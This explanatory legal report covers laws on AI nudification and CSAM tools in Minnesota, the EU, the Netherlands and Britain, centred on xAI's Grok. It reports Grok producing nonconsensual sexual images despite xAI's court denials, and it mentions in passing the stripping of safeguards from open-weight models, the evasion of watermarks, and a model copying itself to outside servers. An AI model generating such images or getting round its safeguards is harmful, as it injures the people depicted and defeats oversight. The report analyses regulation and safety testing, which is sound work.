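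The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI itself is not speaking, noting that the company's own complaint describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The office adds that xAI cannot represent these users, because the company forbids them to make nudified images, bans those who do and has sued one of them.

xAI replies that it does not have to be the speaker. Under a doctrine called overbreadth, a party can challenge a law because it restricts other people's lawful speech. The company also cites *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax did not censor a single word, but it burdened the means of publishing. The state answers that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker.

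xAI has the better argument on whether it can represent its users, at least those who want lawful images. It has no common interest with a man who wants to undress a colleague, but it does share one with a user who wants a swimwear advertisement or a political joke. The overbreadth argument also spares xAI an awkward choice. If it claimed Grok's images as its own speech, the victims suing it elsewhere could quote the claim as evidence that xAI is a content provider without Section 230 immunity.

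### Content or conduct

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that regulates conduct and only incidentally burdens speech faces intermediate scrutiny at most. xAI calls the act "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Minnesota describes it as a rule on conduct that controls whether a tool can have a certain feature.

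Minnesota relies on cases about software that does something illegal. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The court compared these tools to lock picks for breaking into bookshops, and said such picks have no more to do with expression than any other burglar's tools. The state also cites a 2026 ruling in which another appeals court did not treat computer code for 3D-printing guns as expressive.

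But the Minnesota act looks like a rule about content, even though it punishes the owner of the tool. Nobody can tell whether an edit was illegal without checking which parts of the body the picture shows, and the same editing feature can lawfully add a hat to a photograph. A lock pick, by contrast, works the same way whatever the books in the shop contain.

Minnesota can make two arguments that its ban is content-neutral. Courts sometimes treat a law as neutral even when officials must look at the speech to apply it. They have also upheld restrictions on nude dancing that were aimed at crime around the clubs rather than the dance's message. The comparison to nude dancing is weak because a sexual deepfake injures someone through what it shows. A court would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny if it treated the images as speech.

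The law could survive strict scrutiny, because xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from distributing fake nude images without consent. The dispute would then be whether Minnesota could protect victims just as well with a narrower law. xAI points to existing laws on distribution, including the Take It Down Act. The state replies that those laws help only after the image has been made and found, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. That is a good reason to regulate the tool as well as its users, but not a reason for the rule to cover so many lawful images.

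### Does the act cover too much?

xAI is challenging the act as a whole, before the state has applied it to anyone. To win on overbreadth, it must show that the act's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court emphasised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that such challenges are hard to win.

The company says the act could make it liable for an edit that the person in the photograph requested, and for images like several that its complaint offers as examples. In one, which President Trump posted, he and members of his cabinet sit in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool in bathing suits. Another shows the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers.

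The state argues that parody is exempt because the act covers only images that a reasonable person would believe. But under the definition, the test is whether the viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the scene is believable. A viewer could know that the cabinet never went bathing and still believe that the image shows what the president's chest looks like. The state is also inconsistent on this point. It suggests in its brief that a satirist can lawfully depict a politician as a shirtless strongman by using Photoshop instead of an automatic tool, but a satirist wouldn't need to avoid automatic tools if parody were exempt.

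The state's answer on consent is that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one. It relies again on *Green*, where the court said that a teacher who could not copy film clips for a lesson could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. A camera is enough for someone who wants an accurate photograph, but it cannot show a patient in advance how reconstructive surgery might look.

The state has a stronger argument when it questions how often such cases arise. xAI reported more than 70,000 suspected cases of child exploitation to the national clearinghouse in 2026 and suspended more than 50,000 accounts, but it gave no comparable figure for lawful images that the act would forbid. A court that follows *Moody* strictly could reject the challenge for this reason alone, even if it found some of the company's examples convincing.

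Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for xAI but argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the law is badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. He compares it with an earlier Minnesota law that made it a crime to distribute private sexual images without consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that law in *State v. Casillas* (2020), even under strict scrutiny, because it was narrow. Prosecutors had to prove intentional distribution, a lack of consent and a reasonable expectation of privacy. The law also had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment, scientific research and matters of public interest.

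The nudification act contains none of these limits. Masnick also objects to calling it a CSAM law, since it applies equally to adults and other laws already ban sexual imagery of children. Minnesota's brief begins with CSAM. In *Casillas*, the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech and upheld the "revenge porn" law because of its limits, but the brief cites the case as if the court had found all "revenge porn" unprotected by the Constitution. The decision therefore helps xAI more than the brief suggests.

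The act is also weak because it has no knowledge requirement. An AI company that could owe $500,000 for an edit it did not know about has a strong reason to block harmless requests, much as the ordinance in *Smith v. California* gave booksellers a reason to drop lawful books. Minnesota replies that xAI knows what its users do, because it counts and reports them. That may be true of xAI, but the act would also apply to a small developer with good filters that one user evaded.

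The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final act. It told reporters that the First Amendment protects the creation of nudification technology, though it also wanted remedies for people harmed by the images. A court could rule for xAI on narrower grounds, by holding that states may regulate these tools only if they include an exception for consent and some protection for companies that take reasonable precautions. Minnesota could then pass a narrower law that still covered nearly all the abuse its witnesses described.

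### *Bernstein* and computer code as speech

The idea that software can be speech became prominent in a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. Since posting code on the internet counted as exporting it, he needed a licence to publish.

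In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that officials could block speech before anyone heard it. It gave them almost unlimited discretion and did not guarantee prompt court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer.

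*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the court never issued a final decision. The panel had also stressed that its reasoning did not cover all software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It held that the government could regulate what the program did for reasons unrelated to the ideas the code expressed.

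Neither case helps xAI much with Grok. Minnesota's act does not stop the company from publishing source code or writing about how its model works, and Grok's users never see its code. *Bernstein* would be more relevant if Minnesota relied on the word "download" in its act to pursue a researcher who posted software for others to study. Even then, a model's weights are a poor match for Bernstein's program, because people cannot read billions of numbers as an explanation of an idea.

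### xAI's suits against Colorado and California

xAI has also attacked a law that has nothing to do with sexual images. Colorado's general AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI sued in 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side.

xAI argued that the act would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on discrimination. This is a claim of compelled speech, which requires a speaker whose message the state is altering. In Colorado, xAI therefore had to present its choices about how Grok responds as its own expression, whereas in Minnesota it relies heavily on the rights of its users. The two positions are compatible, since an act of communication can involve more than one person's rights, but the Colorado position sits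 less comfortably with xAI's claim in other cases that users determine the content.

The Justice Department had a different objection, based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the act pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not work against the Minnesota act, which does not treat people differently by race or sex. The department still backed xAI against Minnesota too, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. The protection for child-safety laws in Trump's executive order did not prevent this, because it covers only his proposal to Congress.

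Colorado had one advantage over Minnesota, because a system that scores job applicants produces a decision about a person, and courts have long treated discriminatory hiring as conduct even when an employer carries it out with words. A picture is much closer to traditional speech. But the Colorado act was meant to cover many kinds of systems and decisions, which gave its opponents more possible applications to attack.

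In California, xAI is challenging a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company claims the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026).

### Rules on what frontier models may produce

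If the Eighth Circuit accepted Minnesota's view that a ban on a feature regulates conduct, states could restrict the output of other models more easily. A law against models that write working malware or give instructions for making a nerve agent would also be a ban on a feature. But the same reasoning could support a law against chatbots that mock the governor, so the court would need another principle to prevent censorship. Minnesota suggests one in its brief by stressing that the act does not favour some ideas over others. That principle would rule out the law on mockery, but not a ban on all political satire.

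A ruling that Grok's images are protected speech would make laws against dangerous AI output harder, but not impossible, to defend. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, and a ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent could be narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. The state would need evidence that the model's answers gave people dangerous help they could not easily find elsewhere. A broad duty to prevent "harmful" output would probably fail because it would cover too many lawful answers.

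The court could also reject the act solely because it doesn't require knowledge or a lack of consent. Legislators could fairly easily add a consent exception to a law on intimate images. A knowledge requirement would be a bigger problem for laws on frontier models, because a developer rarely knows what its model generates for a particular user. Such laws would probably have to punish companies for ignoring known dangers or failing to take reasonable precautions, rather than for each forbidden answer.

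None of these rulings would directly affect requirements to protect a model from theft or test it before release, because those requirements do not forbid any particular output. A requirement to publish the test results would raise the compelled-speech question that xAI is litigating in California.

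## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

After Grok flooded X with sexualised images, the European Union amended its existing general AI law, the AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems built to make sexual deepfakes or CSAM, along with other systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban avoids two weaknesses that critics found in Minnesota's statute, because it allows images made with consent and spares companies that take adequate precautions. It came too late to shape the Act's basic design, but it could become a model for bans on other kinds of output.

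### How the AI Act sorts AI

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The act bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but their providers (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most other systems, the act requires little beyond labelling some AI-generated content.

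Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable ones, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

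### A ban inside a package of delays

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the act easier for companies to follow. The proposal came a month before the Grok episode and did not include a nudification ban. A coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament then pressed for one, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. On March 11, 2026, centre-right and centre-left members agreed on a package that combined the ban with lighter rules for AI in products such as medical devices and industrial machinery.

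Parliament adopted this position on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, as The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reported. In May, its negotiators reached a deal with the Council, which represents the national governments. Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The EU published the amendments in its Official Journal on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

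The package delayed most duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The package also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and moved machinery largely to its own sector's rules. The core duties for general-purpose models and their dates did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*.

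The ban probably made this loosening easier to accept. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through Parliament, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprinted. But the package had a good chance of passing without the ban, because without the package the first high-risk duties would have started on August 2, before companies had the standards they needed to comply. The votes don't prove that the ban won support, since the majority shrank between March and June although both versions contained it.

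The EU's nudification ban took effect less than five months after publication, while people rejected by hiring software must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's main protections. This resembles Trump's executive order, which exempts child-safety laws from a wider effort to displace state AI laws.

### What the ban covers

The amendment added two prohibitions to the eight already in the act. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

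A provider may not offer a system intended to generate sexual deepfakes. It also may not offer a system if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the system's design makes generating such deepfakes a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The ban therefore covers more than purpose-built nudification apps, but not every system that could produce a sexual deepfake.

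The act also bans using any AI system to make this material. That ban applies only to a "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A business that makes fake nude images for customers therefore breaks the AI Act, while making one of a colleague at home for personal use is a matter for criminal law.

The preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, limits intimate parts mainly to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would fall outside this definition. So would the image of Trump's cabinet in bathing suits that xAI used to argue against Minnesota's broader law. Satire is not a defence if the nudity looks real, because the test in the preamble is whether the body is credible, however absurd the scene.

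Purpose-built tools can stay on the market if they reliably collect the consent of the person shown and can demonstrate it. The preamble mentions virtual try-on apps and medical simulations as lawful uses. It also allows for testing whether a system can produce CSAM, but only where national law recognises a defence for such work.

### What a general image editor must do

Suppose a company offers an editor that can change anything in a photograph. Nudification is not the editor's purpose, so its legality depends on the second situation. After Grok, the company would struggle to argue that requests to undress people were unforeseeable. If ordinary requests repeatedly produced nudified pictures, the outcome would also be reproducible, and the company could lawfully offer the editor only with adequate safeguards.

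The preamble suggests removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive accounts. The Tennessee plaintiffs accuse xAI of neglecting much the same measures. A company does not need all of them, but its safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable ways of getting around them. It must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

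The act is less clear about how many failures it allows. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users made a million attempts and the filters stopped 99.9 percent, a thousand images would still get through. A company could call that a sufficient reduction, and a regulator could reasonably disagree. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

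Even with this uncertainty, careful companies fare better under this rule than under Minnesota's. A European company has to show that its precautions were adequate, and it has a reason to keep improving them because the standard rises with the state of the art. The drawback is less certainty for small developers, who may not know what the state of the art is. The ban also applies to systems and not to models as such, so its effect on a developer that publishes only a model's weights is harder to predict.

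### The first days of enforcement

For all but smaller companies, the maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, part of the Commission. The omnibus gave the office exclusive power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X meets both descriptions.

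*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) put the number at nine of the ten most popular. An accessible site could still be legal if it had added checks for consent, but outsiders could not verify the sites' safeguards. The first day is also too early to judge enforcement.

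The European Commission started with the companies that lead users to these tools, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The requests are based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on online intermediaries. They may achieve more than pursuing anonymous operators one at a time.

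### The Digital Services Act case against X

The DSA is also the basis of the Commission's main case over Grok. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or minors. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks.

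The Commission opened the case on January 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the legal basis as the duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35 and a reporting duty in Article 42. The Commission could therefore find a violation if X released a risky feature without examining it first, and would not have to prove that X itself created any image.

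*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The DSA covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the platform itself, which weakens any argument by X that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system.

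The case against X was still open in early December and could end in a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over CSAM, where illegality is clearest, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The case is a fair test of the Commission's resolve, but ten months is not long for such cases. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

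Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only better enforcement of its existing rules. For Grok, the DSA and the AI Act overlap heavily. The omnibus makes X's risk assessment under the DSA the starting point for examining Grok under the AI Act, though officials may use information from one investigation in the other only if the company agrees. But small nudification sites have too few users for the DSA's risk duties to apply, so the new ban fills a gap there.

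The Meta case shows that these duties already cover harms unrelated to sex. The Commission had also applied the DSA to Grok before the nudification scandal. In September 2025 it sent X questions about the chatbot that covered antisemitic posts, according to a Commission text carried by IT-Online. A ruling that X should have assessed Grok before releasing it would nonetheless affect other AI features on large platforms, whatever harm they threatened. A sexual deepfake case could therefore have wide effects by settling the meaning of a general law, as the American consumer protection suits could. Those effects would not extend to a chatbot unconnected to a very large platform or search engine.

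### The Amsterdam order

A Dutch court acted much faster than the Commission. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in interim proceedings, in which a judge can order urgent measures before a full trial. On March 26, the same day as Parliament's first vote, the court prohibited xAI from generating sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent. It also prohibited xAI from producing or distributing CSAM there.

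The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) rests on two general laws. For images of real people, the judge relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because altering a recognisable person's photograph means processing that person's data. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may show a child who does not exist and so has no data to process, so for CSAM the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which also covers conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour.

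The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had effective safeguards in place. But on March 9, the day their lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still make such images, Offlimits used it to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had consented. The companies replied that Grok refused when they repeated the requests, but the judge did not think this removed the doubt about their safeguards. They had also claimed that generating CSAM was impossible while admitting that no safeguard could be perfect, and they had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are prohibited.

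xAI again argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images, because a Dutch court can issue an injunction without deciding that. It was enough that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the appropriate party to prevent the abuse. This makes the order a poor precedent for damages claims, but a useful one for anyone who wants a court to order changes to an AI product.

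Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it violates the order, up to a maximum of €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. That maximum is modest for a business of this size, so the order's effect depends partly on the companies' willingness to obey it. The two X companies also may not offer Grok on X while it violates the prohibitions that apply to them.

Offlimits (2026) says the order effectively applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. This is plausible in practice, but the order itself protects only people living in the Netherlands. The judge also declined to rule on whether X's American company may distribute sexual images of fictional children outside the Netherlands.

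Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) suggested that the order could set a precedent in Europe. Courts in other EU countries do not have to follow an interim Dutch decision, but they apply the same GDPR. The privacy reasoning could also apply to a fake video of a real person confessing to a crime, since it uses that person's data. It would not cover malware or instructions for making a weapon, which need not involve personal data.

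### Safeguards against other outputs

Legislators could easily adapt the nudification ban to other outputs. For example, they could replace sexual deepfakes with instructions for making a nerve agent and keep the rest of the wording, including the duty to correct reported misuse. None of the eight older bans in the AI Act is based on missing safeguards, so the amendment added a new kind of rule to the general law. The Commission must review the list of bans regularly, but as of early December, the EU does not appear to have extended this kind of ban to any output outside sexual abuse.

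The approach works best when a filter can recognise the forbidden output and blocking it takes little away from users. Sexual deepfakes mostly meet these conditions. A filter cannot detect whether someone consented, but a company can refuse all realistic nudes of real people without making its editor much less useful. Code that exploits a security flaw is harder to ban this way, because an attacker and a company testing its own network may ask for the same code. A ban would need an exception for legitimate security work, and the provider would have to work out who was asking.

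The failure rate that society can accept also depends on the harm. Each sexual deepfake injures someone, but a safeguard that prevents most of them does a great deal of good. A single successful attempt to get instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands might be enough for a disaster, so a standard of "sufficiently reduce" could be too lenient for that risk.

The act's duties for models with systemic risk apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas the nudification ban applies to a system of any size. The duties require developers to look for serious risks themselves, test for them and reduce them, rather than listing forbidden outputs. An official code of practice directs developers to consider weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. These duties were already in force before the Grok scandal, so the nudification ban did not shape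 them. The duties more plausibly influenced the ban, since developers of frontier models were already using refusal training and adversarial testing when the EU wrote it.

A ban on a specific output is easier to enforce than the systemic-risk duties, because a regulator can try the product and see what it makes. The duties depend more on the quality of the developer's own tests, and a company can follow every procedure and still miss a danger. But they can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, or that are not outputs, such as a model copying itself to another company's servers.

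The ban's treatment of modified models is another reason not to copy it directly. A provider is responsible only for what its system can do without significant technical modification. That limit makes sense for sexual deepfakes because someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards can also be a provider, and regulators can pursue whoever offers the altered version to the public. But a ban on help with biological weapons that had the same limit would miss one of the main scenarios that worry safety researchers, in which a skilled group removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and keeps the altered model to itself.

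## Britain's offences for image generators and its rules on testing them

The EU's ban relies mainly on fines against companies, while Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to build or supply AI tools for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and, under a separate offence, nudification tools. The Act also lets ministers authorise people to test AI models, because a tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may commit a crime. The offences concern only sexual imagery, but people who test models for other dangerous capabilities could face a similar legal problem.

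### From images to tools

British law already covered most of the images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans indecent photographs of children, including "pseudo-photographs" that only look like photographs, and a 2009 act covers less realistic pictures such as cartoons. The rules on images of adults are newer. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a real or synthetic intimate image without consent, and a 2025 act added the crimes of creating a synthetic one or asking someone else to. The 2025 act's crimes took effect on February 6, 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). A minister signed the regulations on January 15, the day after X restricted Grok's image editing.

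Offenders were adapting ordinary image models to produce CSAM and selling the adapted versions, which were still legal even though their output was not. The government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It also found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

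Ministers originally wanted to close a loophole that protected AI firms from prosecution, according to PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models*. The final offence is narrower. The factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had proposed a broader version, complained that the government had deliberately limited the offence to files created exclusively for abuse, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. The House of Commons Library says the government added the nudification offence later, while the bill was in the Lords.

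### What the two offences require

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, as well as possessing, supplying or offering such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model's weights as well as a website.

Prosecutors therefore do not need to argue that a specialised model's weights are themselves an illegal image. That argument also looks weak. In a November 2026 paper on the technical side of these laws, Mai and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that tested how much of its training data an image model stores. The experiment covered 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures and recovered only 109 near copies.

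The CSAM offence does not state what the defendant must have intended. The words "for use" imply a purpose, and Mai and colleagues read the offence as one based on intent. But someone can be guilty of possessing a model that another person built for abuse. The possessor has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect it. Another defence protects people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

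The nudification offence, in another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), uses a different test. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A court decides whether a thing is for that use by asking what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances, so a company cannot avoid liability by saying that it privately meant its undressing app for artists. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence.

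The company has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool on someone without that person's consent. Like the EU's ban, the British offence therefore leaves room for consensual uses and favours companies that take precautions. Proving that every reasonable step was taken could still be hard for a small developer, who otherwise risks a fine, prison or both.

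The offence is harder to apply to a general-purpose image editor. A reasonable person would probably not think that a company supplies an ordinary editor "for use" as a nudification tool, even if some customers misuse it. That could change if the company advertised sexual features or kept supplying the editor unchanged after widespread abuse. Prosecutors cannot use the offence for Grok's output in January 2026, because it took effect only on June 29.

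The CSAM offence has taken longer to come into force. Ministers choose when most of the act takes effect, and in July the official text still listed this offence as not in force. One possible reason for the delay is that researchers who hold such models for testing would need legal protection first. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under laws of this kind in England and Wales or the United States.

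If a company commits either offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Firms that only host a tool for users are protected until they know what it is. Another section of the act makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority (Kingsley Napley, 2026). That rule could affect AI companies well beyond sexual imagery, but it did not come from deepfake law, as Parliament had introduced a similar rule for economic crimes in 2023.

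### Capable of abuse, or intended for it

A ban on every model capable of making CSAM could cover many general image models whose developers never wanted such output. A ban on models intended for CSAM would avoid this but require proof of the model's purpose. Mai and colleagues examined this problem and others like it by comparing the law of England and Wales with American federal and state law. They looked for rules that depend on a technical judgement and asked whether existing methods could be used to make it. They did not run experiments or generate images, so their paper identifies likely difficulties but does not measure how often those difficulties would defeat a prosecution.

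In one of Mai and colleagues' scenarios, police seize a computer that contains an image generator but no prompts or pictures. An advertisement or a revealing file name could show what the generator was for. Without such evidence, an expert would have to show that the model specialises in abuse. The researchers suggest measuring how readily it produces illegal material compared with other content, or how much it adds to what the original model could already do.

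Neither measurement has an agreed threshold, and even a good threshold would prove intent only indirectly. An incompetent offender may build a model that hardly works, and a well-meaning developer may release one that is very good at something they tried to prevent. A device may also hold several components that can produce illegal images only in combination, so none of them is clearly a generator by itself.

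Capability is easier to measure for nudification. In an audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), cited by Mai and colleagues, 70 percent of 155 face-swap services complied with requests for nude images. This suggests that a capability test would catch a large share of such apps, including some sold for other purposes. But the test itself can create illegal images. Some newer methods analyse a model's internal activity without generating images. They can identify a model specialised for CSAM, but they do not yet show whether a model targets a particular person.

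### Whose face, and whose model

Laws on NCII protect real people, so a court must decide whether an image shows a real person. This is usually easy when someone has edited a photograph, but an image that a model generated from scratch may resemble a real person only slightly. Official guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be. In one study described by Mai and colleagues, software matched synthetic faces to real people in the training data, but human reviewers found that some matches had no visible face and disagreed about others. Tattoos and skin marks can identify people in real photographs, but it is unclear whether they are reliable in synthetic images.

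A numerical threshold would add little when friends and colleagues recognise the victim, since they can testify to a jury. It is more useful to a platform that has to check thousands of images automatically. The gap in the research therefore hinders prevention more than it hinders most criminal trials.

Investigators may also want to trace an image to the model that made it. Some developers add a hidden signal, called a watermark, to their models' output. If an image on a suspect's computer has one, it can help to show whether the suspect created the image or downloaded it. Studies disagree on whether people can remove these watermarks by retraining the model. Researchers are also trying to identify models by behavioural "fingerprints" that survive modification, but others have found ways around the early techniques. For now, tracing is more reliable as supporting evidence than as proof by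 itself.

### When a successful test is a crime

If a developer tests a new image model by asking it for CSAM and the model complies, the developer has created an illegal image and may be holding it on a company computer. xAI gave the Amsterdam court this kind of reason for gaps in its own testing.

The problem is less severe for images of adults, because a company can recruit adults who consent to take part, which children cannot do. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as using lawful substitute images or studying a model without generating anything. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for the illegal material, because a model may represent it differently from the substitute. A developer could therefore release a model that passes every lawful test but still makes CSAM.

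David Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they wanted to test for this material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes amendments that extend a planned exemption for CSAM tests to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and text such as advice on grooming.

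Before the exemption can apply, ministers must write regulations and Parliament must approve them. Ministers can then authorise particular testers, set conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. An authorised tester has a defence to listed crimes, including making indecent images of children and possessing a CSAM generator. Testers can examine both whether someone built a tool to make illegal material and whether people could use it to do so. The scheme therefore covers capability, even though the CSAM offence depends on purpose.

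Hanson told the Lords that testers would face "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government named the Internet Watch Foundation as one possible tester, as MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reported. The power to write the regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but Mai and colleagues reported in November that the scheme was not yet operating, although some coverage had given the impression that testing could begin at once.

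Requiring testers to get approval in advance makes it harder for offenders to pose as researchers. It also favours large companies and established charities over independent researchers, who may find flaws that a company missed or preferred not to look for. A general defence for good-faith testing would help those researchers, but a jury would have to judge each person's motives after the images had been made.

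### Permission without obligation

Kidron objected that the scheme "is permission, not obligation", as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. Her Amendment 209 would have required online service providers to assess the risk that people could use their services to create CSAM. According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a provider covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and reduce it within 14 days. Other companies would have reported to the National Crime Agency.

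Her supporters argued that the new CSAM offence did nothing about general-purpose models that users can manipulate. One pointed out that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued for damages. Byron Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, asked what standard the companies' assessments would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. Hanson thought the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. The Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121 on March 2, 2026.

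Davies identified a weakness, but regulators could address it with guidance and inspections. Hanson's argument depended on how well the Online Safety Act covered AI. A government amendment due for debate later that month would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots. Kidron replied that officials had told her the amendment would not cover all generative models.

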